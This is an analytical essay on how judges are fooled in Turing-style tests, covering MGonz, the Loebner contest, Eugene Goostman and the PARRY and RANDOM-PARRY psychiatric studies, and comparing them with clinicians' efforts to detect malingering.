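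Warwick and Shah consider declaring a conversation void after 15 or 20 seconds of silence, but see several problems. Organizers would have to hold the human players to the same limit, which would make them more mechanical and so easier to imitate. A program could get around the limit by sending a full stop. They also think it unscientific to throw out results because they are unwelcome. Making the judge choose avoids these problems, but it does not help if the human is silent too.

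They also suggest that an intelligent machine might choose to ignore a question it considered rude. In an invented transcript, a judge asks "How old are you?" five times, and the other party objects, then refuses to answer, then stops replying. A person might well do the same. But the judge learns nothing from the silence, because an offended machine and one that is switched off would both be silent.

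### Insults that need no memory

*How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008) describes a rude version of ELIZA that Humphrys wrote as an undergraduate at University College Dublin. If someone typed "You are" and a description, the program might answer "i know i am", followed by the description and "dont rub it in". It answered messages beginning with "yes" with "i dont believe it". Other remarks could get the reply "ah type something interesting or shut up", or a question about the user's sex life. In 1989 Humphrys connected the program, now called MGonz, to the university network BITNET, where it answered his messages while he was logged out. On May 2 a stranger at Drake University in Iowa wrote to him and argued with MGonz for an hour and a half.

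MGonz had "absolutely no memory" and reacted only to the latest message. Most speakers would seem strange within a minute if they forgot everything between sentences, but someone who only wants to offend doesn't need to follow the conversation. The stranger did notice the repetition. He complained that MGonz sounded like a robot and guessed that Humphrys had stored his favorite sayings under special keys, but he never concluded that no person was there. He also kept returning to the subject of his sex life, so the program didn't have to keep the conversation on that topic. Luck also helped when, at one suspicious moment, MGonz remarked that Paris is a beautiful city because the stranger had typed "new", which was on its list of holiday words.

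We can't get a pass rate from this story, because there was no human player for comparison and nobody asked the stranger for a verdict. Several other people who met the program without warning backed off at once. The stranger was also very unlikely to notice a program, because he expected a person. When another programmer put MGonz on a web page in 1998, users knew from the start that it was a program. One of them typed "you are simply responding to stimuli" three times, got three different retorts, and called it a defective program. A program that printed insults at random might have kept the stranger busy nearly as long, although it could not have used his own words against him.

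Humphrys concludes that trickery can pass a Turing test, so passing does not show intelligence. He thinks MGonz contained no more artificial intelligence than ELIZA, and perhaps less, because he put all his work into its personality. Jake Kaufman, who wrote a later chatbot for sexual conversation, told him that the bot had 500 versions of "Huh?" and "I don't understand." A program with that many can fail to understand nearly everything without repeating itself.

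### Whimsical conversation

Hugh Loebner founded a yearly prize for the most humanlike program. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on November 8, 1991, and Shieber was one of its referees. The prize committee knew that programs had no chance in an unrestricted test, so it changed the rules to help them. Judges had to keep to a single topic with each program or human player and talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

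Ten judges with no special knowledge of computing questioned six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. They ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line to show which ones they thought were people.

| Program's topic | Judges who took it for a person |
|---|---|
| Whimsical conversation | 5 of 10 |
| Dissatisfactions in relationships | 2 of 10 |
| Second-grade school topics | 1 of 10 |
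| Burgundy wines | 0 of 10 |
| Dry martinis | 0 of 10 |
| Small talk | 0 of 10 |

On average the judges ranked both people above every program, but 5 out of 10 judges took the whimsical program for a person. The gap between that and none out of 30 is too large to put down to luck, although the programs differed in their writing as well as their topics.

Narrowing the subject evidently did not help the programs on wine and martinis much. Shieber attributes this to the committee restricting the subject but not the task. A calculating machine that multiplies only even numbers is no easier to build than one that multiplies any numbers, and a program that discusses only Burgundy still has to understand whatever a judge says about Burgundy. It is also hard to say where a subject ends. A judge asked the human player whose topic was Shakespeare why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet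 on the Hudson", and the referees worried about whether this was allowed. The player answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare.

Whimsical conversation is a style that can be used with any subject. Joseph Weintraub's program used ELIZA's methods and made obvious mistakes. When one judge wrote that a poet's whimsy differs from most people's, the program repeated the whole message and asked how the judge knew this. That reply would have been a failure in a discussion of wine, but here a judge could take it for whimsy. A judge could have excused absurd remarks printed at random in the same way. Shieber calls the entry "unfalsifiable" because of its choice of topic alone.

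The rule against trickery also protected the program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, and then, when Shieber said the rules forbade this, asking the same question several times. The rules forbade that too. Shieber still thought that Weintraub "heartily deserved to win" for finding the loophole. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, under the topic "men vs. women". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) reports that he also won the third contest.

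Part of the 1991 result may be due to the scoring. Equipment failures had removed two of the four human players, and the organizers had told judges that at least two of the parties were people. With only two people left, a judge who mistook one of them for a machine had to mistake a machine for a person. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who organized the contest, replied that this could have forced at most two of the errors. He added that three of the five judges who misjudged Weintraub's program had ranked it above one or both of the real people. Shieber answered that the program's whimsy explained those rankings, and that the two forced errors were his complaint. Without two of its five votes, Weintraub's program would still have fooled more judges than any other.

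Three judges also took the Shakespeare enthusiast, who was human, for a machine, at least one of them because they thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. A judge's verdict depends on what the judge believes the target would say, and this judge did not expect a person to have expert knowledge.

### Eugene Goostman and the 30 percent threshold

Eugene Goostman was a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. At the Royal Society event where Cleverbot fell silent, Eugene convinced 33 percent of the judges that it was the boy, according to The Irish Times' *Chatbot's 'Eugene' convinces people it is teenage boy*. Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (2015) calls it the first computer to pass the Turing test.

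In explaining why the program succeeded, the university mentions idiosyncrasy, inquisitiveness and "the odd grammatical error". None of these takes much ability. A judge may attribute odd remarks to the boy's age and bad grammar to his limited English. Asking a question changes the subject, and the judge's answer uses up some of the five minutes.

Popular Science's *Did A Chatbot Really Pass The Turing Test?* calls the boy's background "a crutch" and says it is insulting to 13-year-olds and to people who speak English as a second language, since many of them can hold a conversation without changing the subject at random. If so, a real Ukrainian boy would have been harder to imitate than the one the judges imagined. Putting such a boy at the second terminal would have made the test harder to pass, because judges could have seen which conversational lapses his age and English actually explain.

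The pass mark is also disputed. Warwick and Shah get it by subtracting the 70 percent in Turing's forecast from 100. The subtraction is correct, but Turing did not say a machine that fulfilled the forecast would be intelligent. In 1952 he said the machine should fool "a considerable portion" of a jury, but he gave no figure. In *Turing's Imitation Game*, Shah (2016) makes a more cautious claim than the university's announcement did. She says the event could be seen as meeting a first challenge, in which 30 percent of the judges identify the machine wrongly, but adds that this rests on one reading of one statement by Turing and that the kinds of machines he envisaged do not yet exist.

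Goostman's 33 percent exceeded the pass mark by about one judge in thirty. Brother Jerome had reached the same percentage at Reading with its blank messages. Goostman's result is more impressive, because a third of the judges believed the boy was real, while Brother Jerome's judges were only undecided. But both pass under the organizers' rule. Brother Jerome was the closest these contests came to a trivial baseline, though an unplanned one. A program that printed boyish remarks and questions from a list, regardless of what the judge wrote, would have been a more useful baseline, but the organizers do not report trying one.

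Gonçalves defends the Turing test by arguing that programs like these were never eligible for it. On this reading, Turing asked whether a machine could learn to converse, and Weizenbaum later replaced that question with how easily a simple program could fool people. Turing expected a machine's humanlike mistakes to come from learning, without special coaching. In a 1951 lecture he said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into a form decided in advance. Gonçalves concludes that a machine qualifies only if nobody built it specifically to pass.

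This condition would exclude ELIZA, MGonz, Weintraub's program and Goostman. But the evidence from Turing is mixed, since he also allowed the machine to make deliberate arithmetical mistakes and, in the 1952 discussion, to use all sorts of tricks. The condition is hard to apply, because a judge who sees only the replies cannot tell how the machine was built. Gonçalves compares a test without this condition to an experiment that a physicist must check for sabotage beforehand. The organizers of a contest with a cash prize are in roughly the same position as that physicist.

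### One question for four people

Suppose a judge asks "Why does ice float on water?" and believes the respondent is a physicist, a therapist, a child writing in a second language, or a patient who rarely speaks.

| Target | Replies the judge would accept | What a program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Physicist | A correct explanation in any wording: water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it | Knowledge of density, and some grasp of the question |
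| Therapist | The same explanation, or "Why does that interest you?", or "Go on" | A few templates |
| Child writing in a second language | A simple or misspelled explanation, a wrong one, "i forget", a joke, or a question about the judge's favorite ice cream | A list of remarks with some spelling mistakes |
| Silent patient | No reply, or a word or two about anything | Nothing |

The physicist has to express one particular idea, although there are many ways to word it. The therapist may express it or avoid it, and the child may also get it wrong. The patient does not even have to answer the question. A polished paragraph on density would look odd from the child and odder from the patient, but a program that cannot explain density can easily avoid writing one.

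If the judge then asks whether ice would float in pure alcohol, the physicist has to work out that it would sink, because alcohol is less dense than ice. The therapist can ask what made the judge think of alcohol. The child can say "i am 13, i dont drink", and the patient can stay silent.

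## Psychiatrists judging PARRY, a simulated paranoid patient

Unlike the silent patient in Weizenbaum's parody, a paranoid patient answers questions and often says a good deal. PARRY, the program he was parodying, had to produce replies that made some sense. Colby and several colleagues at Stanford University built it in 1971 as a theory of paranoia that runs on a computer. Paranoia is a persistent suspicion that other people intend harm, sometimes with fixed false beliefs about who they are and what they are planning. The group spent the next eight years testing PARRY on psychiatrists, and also ran the same test on a trivial baseline, a version of PARRY that understood nothing.

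### How PARRY works

An interviewer types one sentence or question at a time in ordinary English. PARRY searches each message for stored word patterns and classifies it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral (Colby and Hilf, 1972, *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients ...*). Malevolent messages include insults ("You are mentally ill"), attempts at control ("You belong in a hospital") and threats. Asking whether the Mafia knows the patient is there counts as a threat.

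The program keeps three numbers, labelled fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raises anger, a threat raises fear, and mistrust depends on both. Friendly and neutral messages lower all three. PARRY then picks a reply from lists of sentences its programmers wrote in advance. The choice depends on the type of message, the current topic, earlier topics and the three numbers. For example, if an insult has made anger high while fear and mistrust are moderate, PARRY picks from a list of hostile replies, such as "Do you know what you are doing?"

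If no pattern matches, PARRY prints a request for clarification, continues with its topic or starts a new one. A wrong match can produce a stranger reply. *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test* (Rapp, 1990) quotes an interview in which somebody asks whether the patient could pay rent and buy food when he is out of the hospital. PARRY prints "It's about eight o'clock", presumably because it matched the word "when".

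PARRY searches for insults because Colby's theory holds that paranoid thinking is a way of avoiding humiliation. Colby's group made two versions of the program. The strong version has delusions about the Mafia, and its three numbers rise quickly. The weak version only hints at suspicion.

### Eight interviews by teletype

Colby's group at first did not ask judges to find the machine, because a judge who knows about a program tries to expose it and stops asking what a psychiatrist would ask a patient, according to Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*. They adapted a design by the psychologist Robert Abelson, in which judges try to tell, for example, a man's work from a woman's, and the experimenter secretly replaces the man with a program. If judges correctly pick the real man 70 percent of the time, a program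 they pick as the man 90 percent of the time is "too male", and one they pick 55 percent of the time is "not male enough". The programmer can use either result to work out what to change.

Colby's group tested for paranoia instead of maleness. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a hospitalized paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype. The psychiatrists knew that a computer carried the messages but not that it might be writing some of them, although a few suspected this. After each reply, they rated its paranoia from 0 to 9 and explained the rating on tape.

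The test's setup helped PARRY a little. Sylvia Weber, one of the researchers, corrected any misspellings in each message before PARRY received it, because a typing error could make its pattern matching fail. There were also very few real patients. The 1971 report counts four, one of whom took part four times, and *Validation* counts three, one of whom took part six times. On either count, the judges compared PARRY largely with one man.

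The taped comments show how psychiatrists could interpret PARRY's mistakes as symptoms. One asked if the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY printed "No one has any power over gangsters". The psychiatrist called this a non-sequitur, then suggested that the patient had become too defensive about the underworld to answer directly. When the same psychiatrist asked why the patient had brought up the underworld, PARRY asked what information the doctor had on it. The psychiatrist thought this evasiveness was "pretty characteristic" of paranoia. Three clinicians who tried early versions of PARRY also mistook the program's faults for illness, but they diagnosed brain damage because its irrelevant replies looked like inattention and poor understanding.

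Colby's group then mailed transcripts to 105 other psychiatrists, and 33 returned usable ratings. Each psychiatrist received an interview with PARRY, one with a paranoid patient, and one with a nonparanoid patient. Nearly all the ratings of the nonparanoid patient were zero, so the psychiatrists were not judging everyone interviewed by teletype to be paranoid.

Including those made by the eight interviewers, there were 41 comparisons between PARRY and a paranoid patient, six of them ties. PARRY got the higher final rating in 15 of the other 35, or 43 percent. Colby and colleagues took this as a success because it does not differ reliably from 50 percent. But the figure combines very different results for the program's two versions. The strong version got the higher rating in 11 of 13 comparisons and the weak version in only 4 of 22. Psychiatrists could therefore tell both versions from the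 patients by how paranoid they seemed, but the differences partly cancelled out in the combined figure. The split does support Colby and colleagues' claim that changing the program's settings made it seem more or less paranoid, as they had predicted.

### The machine question

Colby's group tested whether judges could identify the machine, mainly "to satisfy the curiosity of colleagues in artificial intelligence". They mailed pairs of transcripts from the eight interviews to 100 psychiatrists and explained that one of each pair came from a computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 picked correctly. The researchers sent the same transcripts to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, because critics might have objected that psychiatrists know nothing about programs. Of the 67 who replied, 32 picked correctly.

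Colby and Hilf published two transcripts, one of a real patient and one of PARRY, that show the kind of evidence the judges had. The patient believes that the Hell's Angels motorcycle gang has ordered his death. When the doctor says that this would be frightening, he asks what the doctor would do in his place. When the doctor remarks that it is nice to have reassuring parents, he asks, "What do you mean by reassuring?" PARRY complains that people stare at it, and when the doctor asks why, it prints "What about my looks?" When the doctor asks if other things are upsetting it, it prints only "Yes." A reader who knows which transcript is which can easily see that the patient responds to what the doctor has just said, while most of PARRY's replies are short and would fit many other questions.

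The psychiatrists who questioned PARRY did not know that a machine was involved, and the judges who did know could not question it. Colby and Hilf conceded that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computing who did the interviewing themselves. They added that the 1971 version of PARRY would not pass such a test.

### RANDOM-PARRY

Colby and Hilf's *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973) describes an experiment with RANDOM-PARRY, a version of the program that printed PARRY's sentences at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the researchers mailed these interviews, each paired with an interview of a patient, to 200 other psychiatrists. Of the 69 who answered which interview was with the machine, 34 were right.

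| Program | Judges | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY | 41 psychiatrists | 21 (51%) | 36–67% |
| PARRY | 67 computer scientists | 32 (48%) | 36–60% |
| RANDOM-PARRY | 69 psychiatrists | 34 (49%) | 37–61% |

RANDOM-PARRY ignores the interviewer's words, so it cannot follow a conversation. Weizenbaum made the same point a year later with an imaginary typewriter, but RANDOM-PARRY was a real program that psychiatrists had judged. Its one advantage over the typewriter was a stock of sentences that Colby's group had written to sound paranoid.

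Twenty of 41 psychiatrists (49 percent) mistook PARRY for the patient, and 35 of 69 (51 percent) made the same mistake about RANDOM-PARRY, which picks its replies at random. Treating these as the chances of passing with and without PARRY's pattern matching gives a likelihood ratio of 0.96. A psychiatrist's vote for PARRY as the human is therefore no evidence that PARRY followed the interview better than RANDOM-PARRY did. *Validation* similarly concludes that a test is probably weak if a random model can pass it.

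The samples are too small to show that the psychiatrists were purely guessing, and they might have been right 60 percent of the time with either program. But the ratings show that even 60 percent would be a poor score against RANDOM-PARRY.

### The dimension question

Colby preferred what he called the dimension question, which asks judges to rate each party on several scales and does not ask them to find a machine. The researchers mailed paired transcripts of PARRY and patients to another 400 psychiatrists, in three groups. Each group rated every reply on four scales from 0 to 9, and about 40 psychiatrists supplied ratings on each scale. There were twelve scales in all:

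- Linguistic noncomprehension, or failing to understand what the interviewer says.
- Thought disorder, in which a person's ideas do not connect.
- Organic brain syndrome, an old term for confusion caused by damage to or disease of the brain.
- Ideas of reference, or believing that unrelated events and remarks are about oneself.
- Bizarreness, delusions, mistrust, suspiciousness, anger, fear, depression and mania.

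PARRY differed significantly from the patients on seven of them. The psychiatrists rated it higher on noncomprehension, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness. The largest gap was on mistrust, where PARRY averaged about 4.4 and the patients 2.3. The patients scored higher only on delusions, where they averaged 3.1 and PARRY 1.5.

The psychiatrists' ratings of PARRY and the patients did not differ significantly on organic brain syndrome, fear, ideas of reference, depression or mania. But the psychiatrists agreed with one another on depression and mania no more than chance would explain, so those two scales could hardly have shown whether PARRY differed from the patients.

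The psychiatrists who received RANDOM-PARRY's interviews also answered the dimension question. The table gives average ratings on the four scales that Colby and Hilf report for both programs. It has a separate patient column for each program because the researchers paired the two programs with different patient interviews.

| Scale | PARRY | Patients paired with PARRY | RANDOM-PARRY | Patients paired with RANDOM-PARRY |
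|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncomprehension | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Thought disorder | 3.78 | 2.29 | 5.94 | 2.99 |
| Bizarreness | 3.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Organic brain syndrome | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

On thought disorder, RANDOM-PARRY scored about twice as high as the patients. We can estimate from this how well the psychiatrists could have done on the machine question. Twenty-six of them rated thought disorder, and the average gap between RANDOM-PARRY and the patient was 2.96 points, with a standard error of 0.36. The standard error is the standard deviation of the individual gaps divided by the square root of the number of judges, so

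standard deviation = 0.36 × √26 ≈ 1.84

If the gaps follow a bell curve, the share of psychiatrists who gave RANDOM-PARRY the higher score is

Φ(2.96/1.84) ≈ 95%

A psychiatrist who always named the more disordered party as the machine would therefore have been right about 95 percent of the time, but the psychiatrists were right 49 percent of the time. For PARRY, the same rule would have been right about 71 percent of the time, but the psychiatrists were right 51 percent of the time.

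### Why the oddness did not give the machine away

To identify the machine, a psychiatrist had to notice that one party's replies did not fit the questions, then decide whether illness or a computer better explained the mismatch. The ratings show that nearly all of them noticed it, so they must have gone wrong, or given up, when they tried to explain it.

Thought disorder helps a judge identify a machine only if the judge considers it more likely in a machine than in a patient. Psychiatrists often see it in patients, and in 1973 few of them had experience of how programs fail. A psychiatrist who thought it equally likely in both could not use it to tell them apart. One who imagined computers as orderly and logical would have taken the more confused party for the human. Others may have guessed correctly that the confusion came from a program. A score of 49 percent could come from a mixture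 of these opinions or from guessing.

The dimension question avoids the problem because psychiatrists do not have to give an explanation. They can rate how well one sentence follows from another without having an opinion about computers. The researcher, who knows which party is the program, can then compare the scores.

The patients in these experiments scored only 0.5 and 0.7 on noncomprehension, so they understood almost everything the doctors typed. A patient can have false beliefs about the Hell's Angels and still follow a question. RANDOM-PARRY passed because the judges were willing to accept more confusion in a paranoid patient than the real patients showed. The result therefore does not show that paranoid patients are as easy to imitate as a sleeping woman. Judges who knew how well such patients usually follow an interview could have detected the program. More time with the transcripts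 would probably not have helped the other judges, since they had already seen the confusion.

Colby and colleagues also found this effect without illness. In informal experiments, ordinary judges could not distinguish a person who joked around or ignored the usual rules of conversation from a program with a limited understanding of language.

### Colby's answer to the critics

Colby did not claim that PARRY's success on the machine question proved much. *Validation* calls the question "too low a hurdle", and its main objection is that a programmer cannot learn what to fix from either result. If the judges had identified PARRY as the program, Colby's group would still have had to find out how they did it. The group learned directly from the ratings that the program needed to understand language better. Researchers can also use ratings to check that a model does not imitate things it is not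 supposed to, such as brain damage.

In 1974 Colby answered the charge that PARRY might have passed its tests only because they were weak. He agreed that the machine question was a weak test, since nobody had worked out how to recognize human behavior over a teletype. But he thought the rating studies were stronger, because they measured how far each version fell short of real patients. On a 0–9 scale of language comprehension, a new version scored 5.48, the previous one 5.25 and the patients 7.42. The improvement was statistically significant but closed only about a tenth of the gap with the patients. Colby said that stronger tests were "certainly needed" and asked for suggestions.

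Colby's defense of the ratings is good, because a rating can show that a program has improved but is still well short of its target, while every pass on the machine question looks the same. But his defense leaves the machine question with little use. It also doesn't support the 1972 report's claim that a simulation is successful if experts cannot distinguish it from the real thing, a standard that RANDOM-PARRY met.

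### Judges who could look for the machine

Nobody had yet questioned PARRY while trying to unmask it. The psychiatrist Jon Heiser, Colby and two colleagues addressed this in a 1979 study, "Can psychiatrists distinguish a computer simulation of paranoia from the real thing?" Rapp, summarizing Colby's account in *Modeling a paranoid mind* (1981), counts ten psychiatrists, who each interviewed a patient and PARRY over a terminal in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes, a few days apart. After every exchange, they said whether they thought they were talking to a person or to PARRY and how confident they were. Five of the ten identified PARRY correctly.

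This is a more demanding test than reading transcripts, and PARRY had improved since 1971. But with only ten judges, the 95 percent confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 24 to 76 percent. If psychiatrists could identify PARRY three times out of four, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result, which requires at least nine correct answers out of ten, only about a quarter of the time. The psychiatrists also interviewed only a patient and PARRY, so we cannot tell if they would have detected RANDOM-PARRY. The study's subtitle refers to "the limitations of Turing-like tests", so the researchers do not seem to have considered the result a triumph.

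In the 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that PARRY's interviewers asked only what a considerate doctor would ask because they thought they were examining a patient, and that a few unexpected questions would have exposed the program. The essay defends Turing's test on the grounds that a machine can pass only if it has a great many other abilities, provided the judge may ask about anything. Restricting the questions removes that guarantee. One of Dennett's examples, borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a sentence about a committee that denied a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence". Working out who "they" are takes some knowledge of committees and parades.

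Dennett is right about the eight original interviews, where the researchers kept the psychiatrists from looking for a machine. His objection applies less to the 1979 study, whose judges were looking for a machine, although they were still conducting a diagnostic interview. It also doesn't fully explain the RANDOM-PARRY result, because ordinary medical questions drew nonsense from the program and the judges still could not say which party was the machine. A question about parade permits would have the same weakness if the judge thought a paranoid patient might refuse to answer it or suspect a trap. It would work only if the judge knew that real patients usually answer such questions.

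Colby's 1981 article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with more than a dozen commentaries. One of them, Carbonell (1981), *Issues in computer modeling of cognitive phenomena*, was written from the viewpoint of artificial intelligence. Rapp mentions a dispute over whether the field was a "cargo cult" science, one that copies the outward form of research without what makes it work. Three commentators cited the psychologist David Rosenhan's study of healthy people who got themselves admitted to psychiatric hospitals, which raises the question of how much a psychiatrist's diagnosis can validate. Three cited the philosopher John Searle, who argues that a program can give all the right answers without understanding them.

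The philosopher Keith Gunderson parodied the imitation game in 1964. In his version, the judge puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to tell from the pressure whether a man or a woman has stepped on it. A box that drops rocks then replaces one of the players. If the judge is wrong as often as before, the box has passed, but nobody would say that it had learned to imitate a person. The parody works because stepping on a toe is a small part of what people do. PARRY's task was much larger, since it had to keep up a conversation for half an hour. RANDOM-PARRY is closer to the box of rocks because its replies never depended on what the judge asked.

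### What the studies established about PARRY

The best-supported finding is that psychiatrists recognized PARRY's conversation as paranoid. They did so before anyone mentioned a simulation, and on the same scale they gave almost all zeros to patients who were not paranoid. The ratings, unlike the answers to the machine question, therefore distinguish between groups that ought to differ, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

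PARRY's rules for choosing a reply also had some effect. RANDOM-PARRY scored 2.95 points above its paired patients on thought disorder, while PARRY scored 1.49 above its own, so the rules removed about half of the excess. There is less evidence that PARRY understood the interviewer. It averaged 2.2 on noncomprehension and RANDOM-PARRY averaged 2.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Validation* describes PARRY as significantly better than the random version on noncomprehension, thought disorder and bizarreness, but the statistical comparison in Colby and Hilf's 1973 report supports this only for the last two.

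The studies do not establish that Colby's theory of humiliation contributed to PARRY's success. Critics had suggested that the stored sentences might be enough by themselves, because they sound so paranoid. Colby called this "a weighty criticism" and replied that the same sentences in random order had scored badly on thought disorder. But those scores measure coherence, so they show only that a program needs some way of fitting its replies to the questions. It could do that without keeping track of fear, anger or insults.

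To test the theory, Colby's group needed ratings of how mistrustful and suspicious RANDOM-PARRY seemed, but none of the four scales they reported for it measures that. If it had scored as high as PARRY, the stored sentences would have accounted for the paranoia. The comparison between the weak and strong versions is also inconclusive, because the strong version had both faster-rising emotions and a set of delusions about the Mafia. A psychiatrist who reads about a plot by gangsters may well rate the program as highly paranoid, whatever made it bring up the plot.

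## Clinicians judging people who fake illness or impairment

Clinicians have long had to deal with people who imitate patients. A driver may fake memory loss after a crash to get more compensation, and a defendant may fake a mental illness to avoid prison. Clinicians call this malingering, which means inventing or grossly exaggerating symptoms for some outside gain. To find out how well clinicians detect it, researchers have asked healthy people to fake symptoms and had clinicians try to tell them apart from real patients. These studies are indistinguishability tests in which people imitate illness or impairment.

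People can perform below their ability at will, but not above it. Denney (2008), in *Negative Response Bias and Malingering during Neuropsychological Assessment in Criminal Forensic Settings*, notes that people cannot "fake good" on a test of ability without cheating. Cheating and luck aside, a score is therefore the minimum a person can do. Someone who recalls four words can remember at least four, but might have been able to recall ten. Impaired performance is thus weak evidence of what someone can do. A patient with amnesia, a healthy person faking amnesia and a program with no memory can all answer "I don't remember".

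Effort can affect test scores more than brain injury does. Denney describes a study of 904 patients in which poor effort lowered average scores 4.5 times as much as moderate to severe brain injury did. Schroeder and Martin (2022), in *Validity Assessment in Clinical Settings*, add that poor effort explained about half of the variation in scores, while the patients' level of consciousness after the injury explained only about 1 percent. These patients were claiming compensation, so effort probably affected their scores more than it would in an ordinary clinic.

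### Faked test results

In 1978 Robert Heaton and colleagues gave a long set of tests to 16 patients with head injuries and 16 healthy volunteers who were faking a head injury. Ten experienced neuropsychologists, who specialize in testing the effects of brain damage, then tried to identify which results were faked, knowing that half were. *Detection of Malingering on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices* (Isler, 1997) reports that their accuracy ranged from chance to about 20 percentage points above it.

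The two groups' scores did differ, and Heaton's team fitted a statistical formula to them that sorted all 32 people correctly. A formula fitted to so many scores from so few people will do worse on new cases, so this result overstates how easy the task was. But Wasyliw and Cavanaugh report in *Simulation of Brain Damage* that a single scale from the personality questionnaire, which counts claims of rare symptoms, also separated the groups. The neuropsychologists saw the same results but made little use of the difference, much as psychiatrists rated RANDOM-PARRY far more disordered than the patients but still failed to identify it.

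Ten years later Faust, Hart and Guilmette asked three healthy children, aged 9 to 12, to do badly on neuropsychological tests, with little advice on how. Of the 42 neuropsychologists who reviewed the results, 93 percent called them abnormal and none suspected faking. In a companion study of adolescents, some clinicians knew that half the cases were faked, but Isler reports that their detection rate was still "well below chance level". They may have been unable to see the difference, or they may have been reluctant to accuse a teenager of faking.

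Critics complained that these reviewers had only a file. In practice, a neuropsychologist can interview the child, talk to the parents and ask for school records. Isler quotes two of these critics, McCaffrey and Lynch, who wrote that the sweeping conclusions drawn from such studies "unjustly malign" the profession.

Other studies have found clinicians harder to fool. In 1983 Goebel reported high accuracy in separating faked from genuine results on the Halstead-Reitan battery, which Heaton's group had also used. In 1997 Trueblood and Binder sent 60 psychologists the test results of real patients already identified as malingerers. The psychologists failed to detect the malingering 0 to 25 percent of the time, depending on the case. This is much better than the results from 1988, but these malingerers may have been clumsier than most, since they had already been caught.

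### Real patients accused of faking

In a study that did include interviews, psychologists and acting coaches trained six professional actors to feign post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The actors then secretly joined a treatment study, according to *Is the emotional Stroop paradigm sensitive to malingering?* (2003). At first the clinicians did not detect them. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* (Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues, 2022) reports that after the researchers revealed that there were fakers among the patients, the clinicians correctly identified 50 percent of the actors but also took 57 percent of the genuine patients for fakers.

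The clinicians were thus slightly more likely to accuse a real patient than an actor. Treating the actors they caught as hits and the patients they accused as false alarms gives

d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.57) ≈ −0.18

which is close to zero. The warning made the clinicians more suspicious, but there is no sign that it helped them see a difference. With only six actors, these percentages are very rough, and a larger study might have found some skill.

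David Rosenhan had reported something similar in the 1973 study that PARRY's commentators cited. In its best-known part, he reported that eight healthy people were admitted to psychiatric hospitals every time they claimed to hear voices, and that the staff never exposed them, although they behaved normally once admitted. Rosenhan also warned one hospital to expect fake patients over the next three months. He said he sent none, but for 41 of the 193 patients admitted in that time, at least one staff member was highly confident that the patient was a fake.

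The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer objected that a doctor has good reason to diagnose psychosis in someone who reports hearing voices. He also argued that the psychiatrists had noticed the symptoms were gone, because the hospitals discharged the fake patients with schizophrenia "in remission", a label they rarely gave real patients. In a 2019 book, the journalist Susannah Cahalan questioned whether Rosenhan had reported the study honestly. She could trace only two of the fake patients besides Rosenhan himself, and he had left one of them out of the results. Rosenhan's hospital record also listed more serious symptoms than his article did. These doubts make the study weak evidence, but the false accusations in the PTSD study do not depend on it.

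### How fakers overshoot

People who fake an impairment have to decide how badly to perform, and most people have a poor idea of how badly real patients perform. In *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery* (2023), Becke, Tucha and colleagues gave the same tests to 57 adults with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), 60 adults without it, and 151 students pretending to have it. In one test, people watched 900 squares on a screen and pressed a button for each of the 50 that darkened. The students did worse overall than the adults with ADHD.

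The researchers set a cut-off for each of 21 measures so that at least 90 percent of the patients would pass it. Of the students, 58.9 percent had five or more results in the suspect range, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the patients. However, the students did not exaggerate on every test. On one that required switching between two rules, fewer students than patients had impaired scores, and the cut-offs caught almost none of the students.

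Fakers have exaggerated their impairment in other studies too. *Assessing believable deficits on measures of attention and information processing capacity* (Strauss, Spellacy and colleagues, 1994) found that people faking a brain injury did worse than people who were not faking, even on a test of reaction time to a sound. *Validation of a New Technique to Detect Malingering of Cognitive Symptoms* attributes such exaggeration to fakers' mistaken beliefs about what brain injury does.

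No clinician tried to identify the students in the ADHD study, so we don't know how many would have fooled one. Heaton's study is better evidence that clinicians can miss a difference that measurement finds, because it compared the two on the same people.

Measurement does not settle individual cases either. Clinicians estimate that about 20 percent of adults assessed for ADHD perform in a way that is not credible. If 20 percent of those assessed were faking, 58.9 percent of the fakers had five suspect results and 10 percent of the real patients did, the probability that a person with five suspect results was faking would be

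(0.20 × 0.589) / (0.20 × 0.589 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 60%

This is three times the starting probability, but two out of five of the people whom the test flagged would be genuine patients.

### Tests that impaired people still pass

A performance validity test is a task that looks difficult but is so easy that even most people with brain damage do well on it. Someone who fails it is probably not trying, or is trying to fail. In the Rey 15-item test, for example, the examiner shows a card with 15 symbols for ten seconds and asks the person to draw as many as they can remember. The number of symbols makes the test look hard, but they form simple sequences of letters, numbers and shapes, so there is little to remember. Wasyliw and Cavanaugh say that most people with a mild intellectual disability can reproduce nine. They add that people who really forget tend to leave out whole rows, while fakers leave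 out single symbols here and there.

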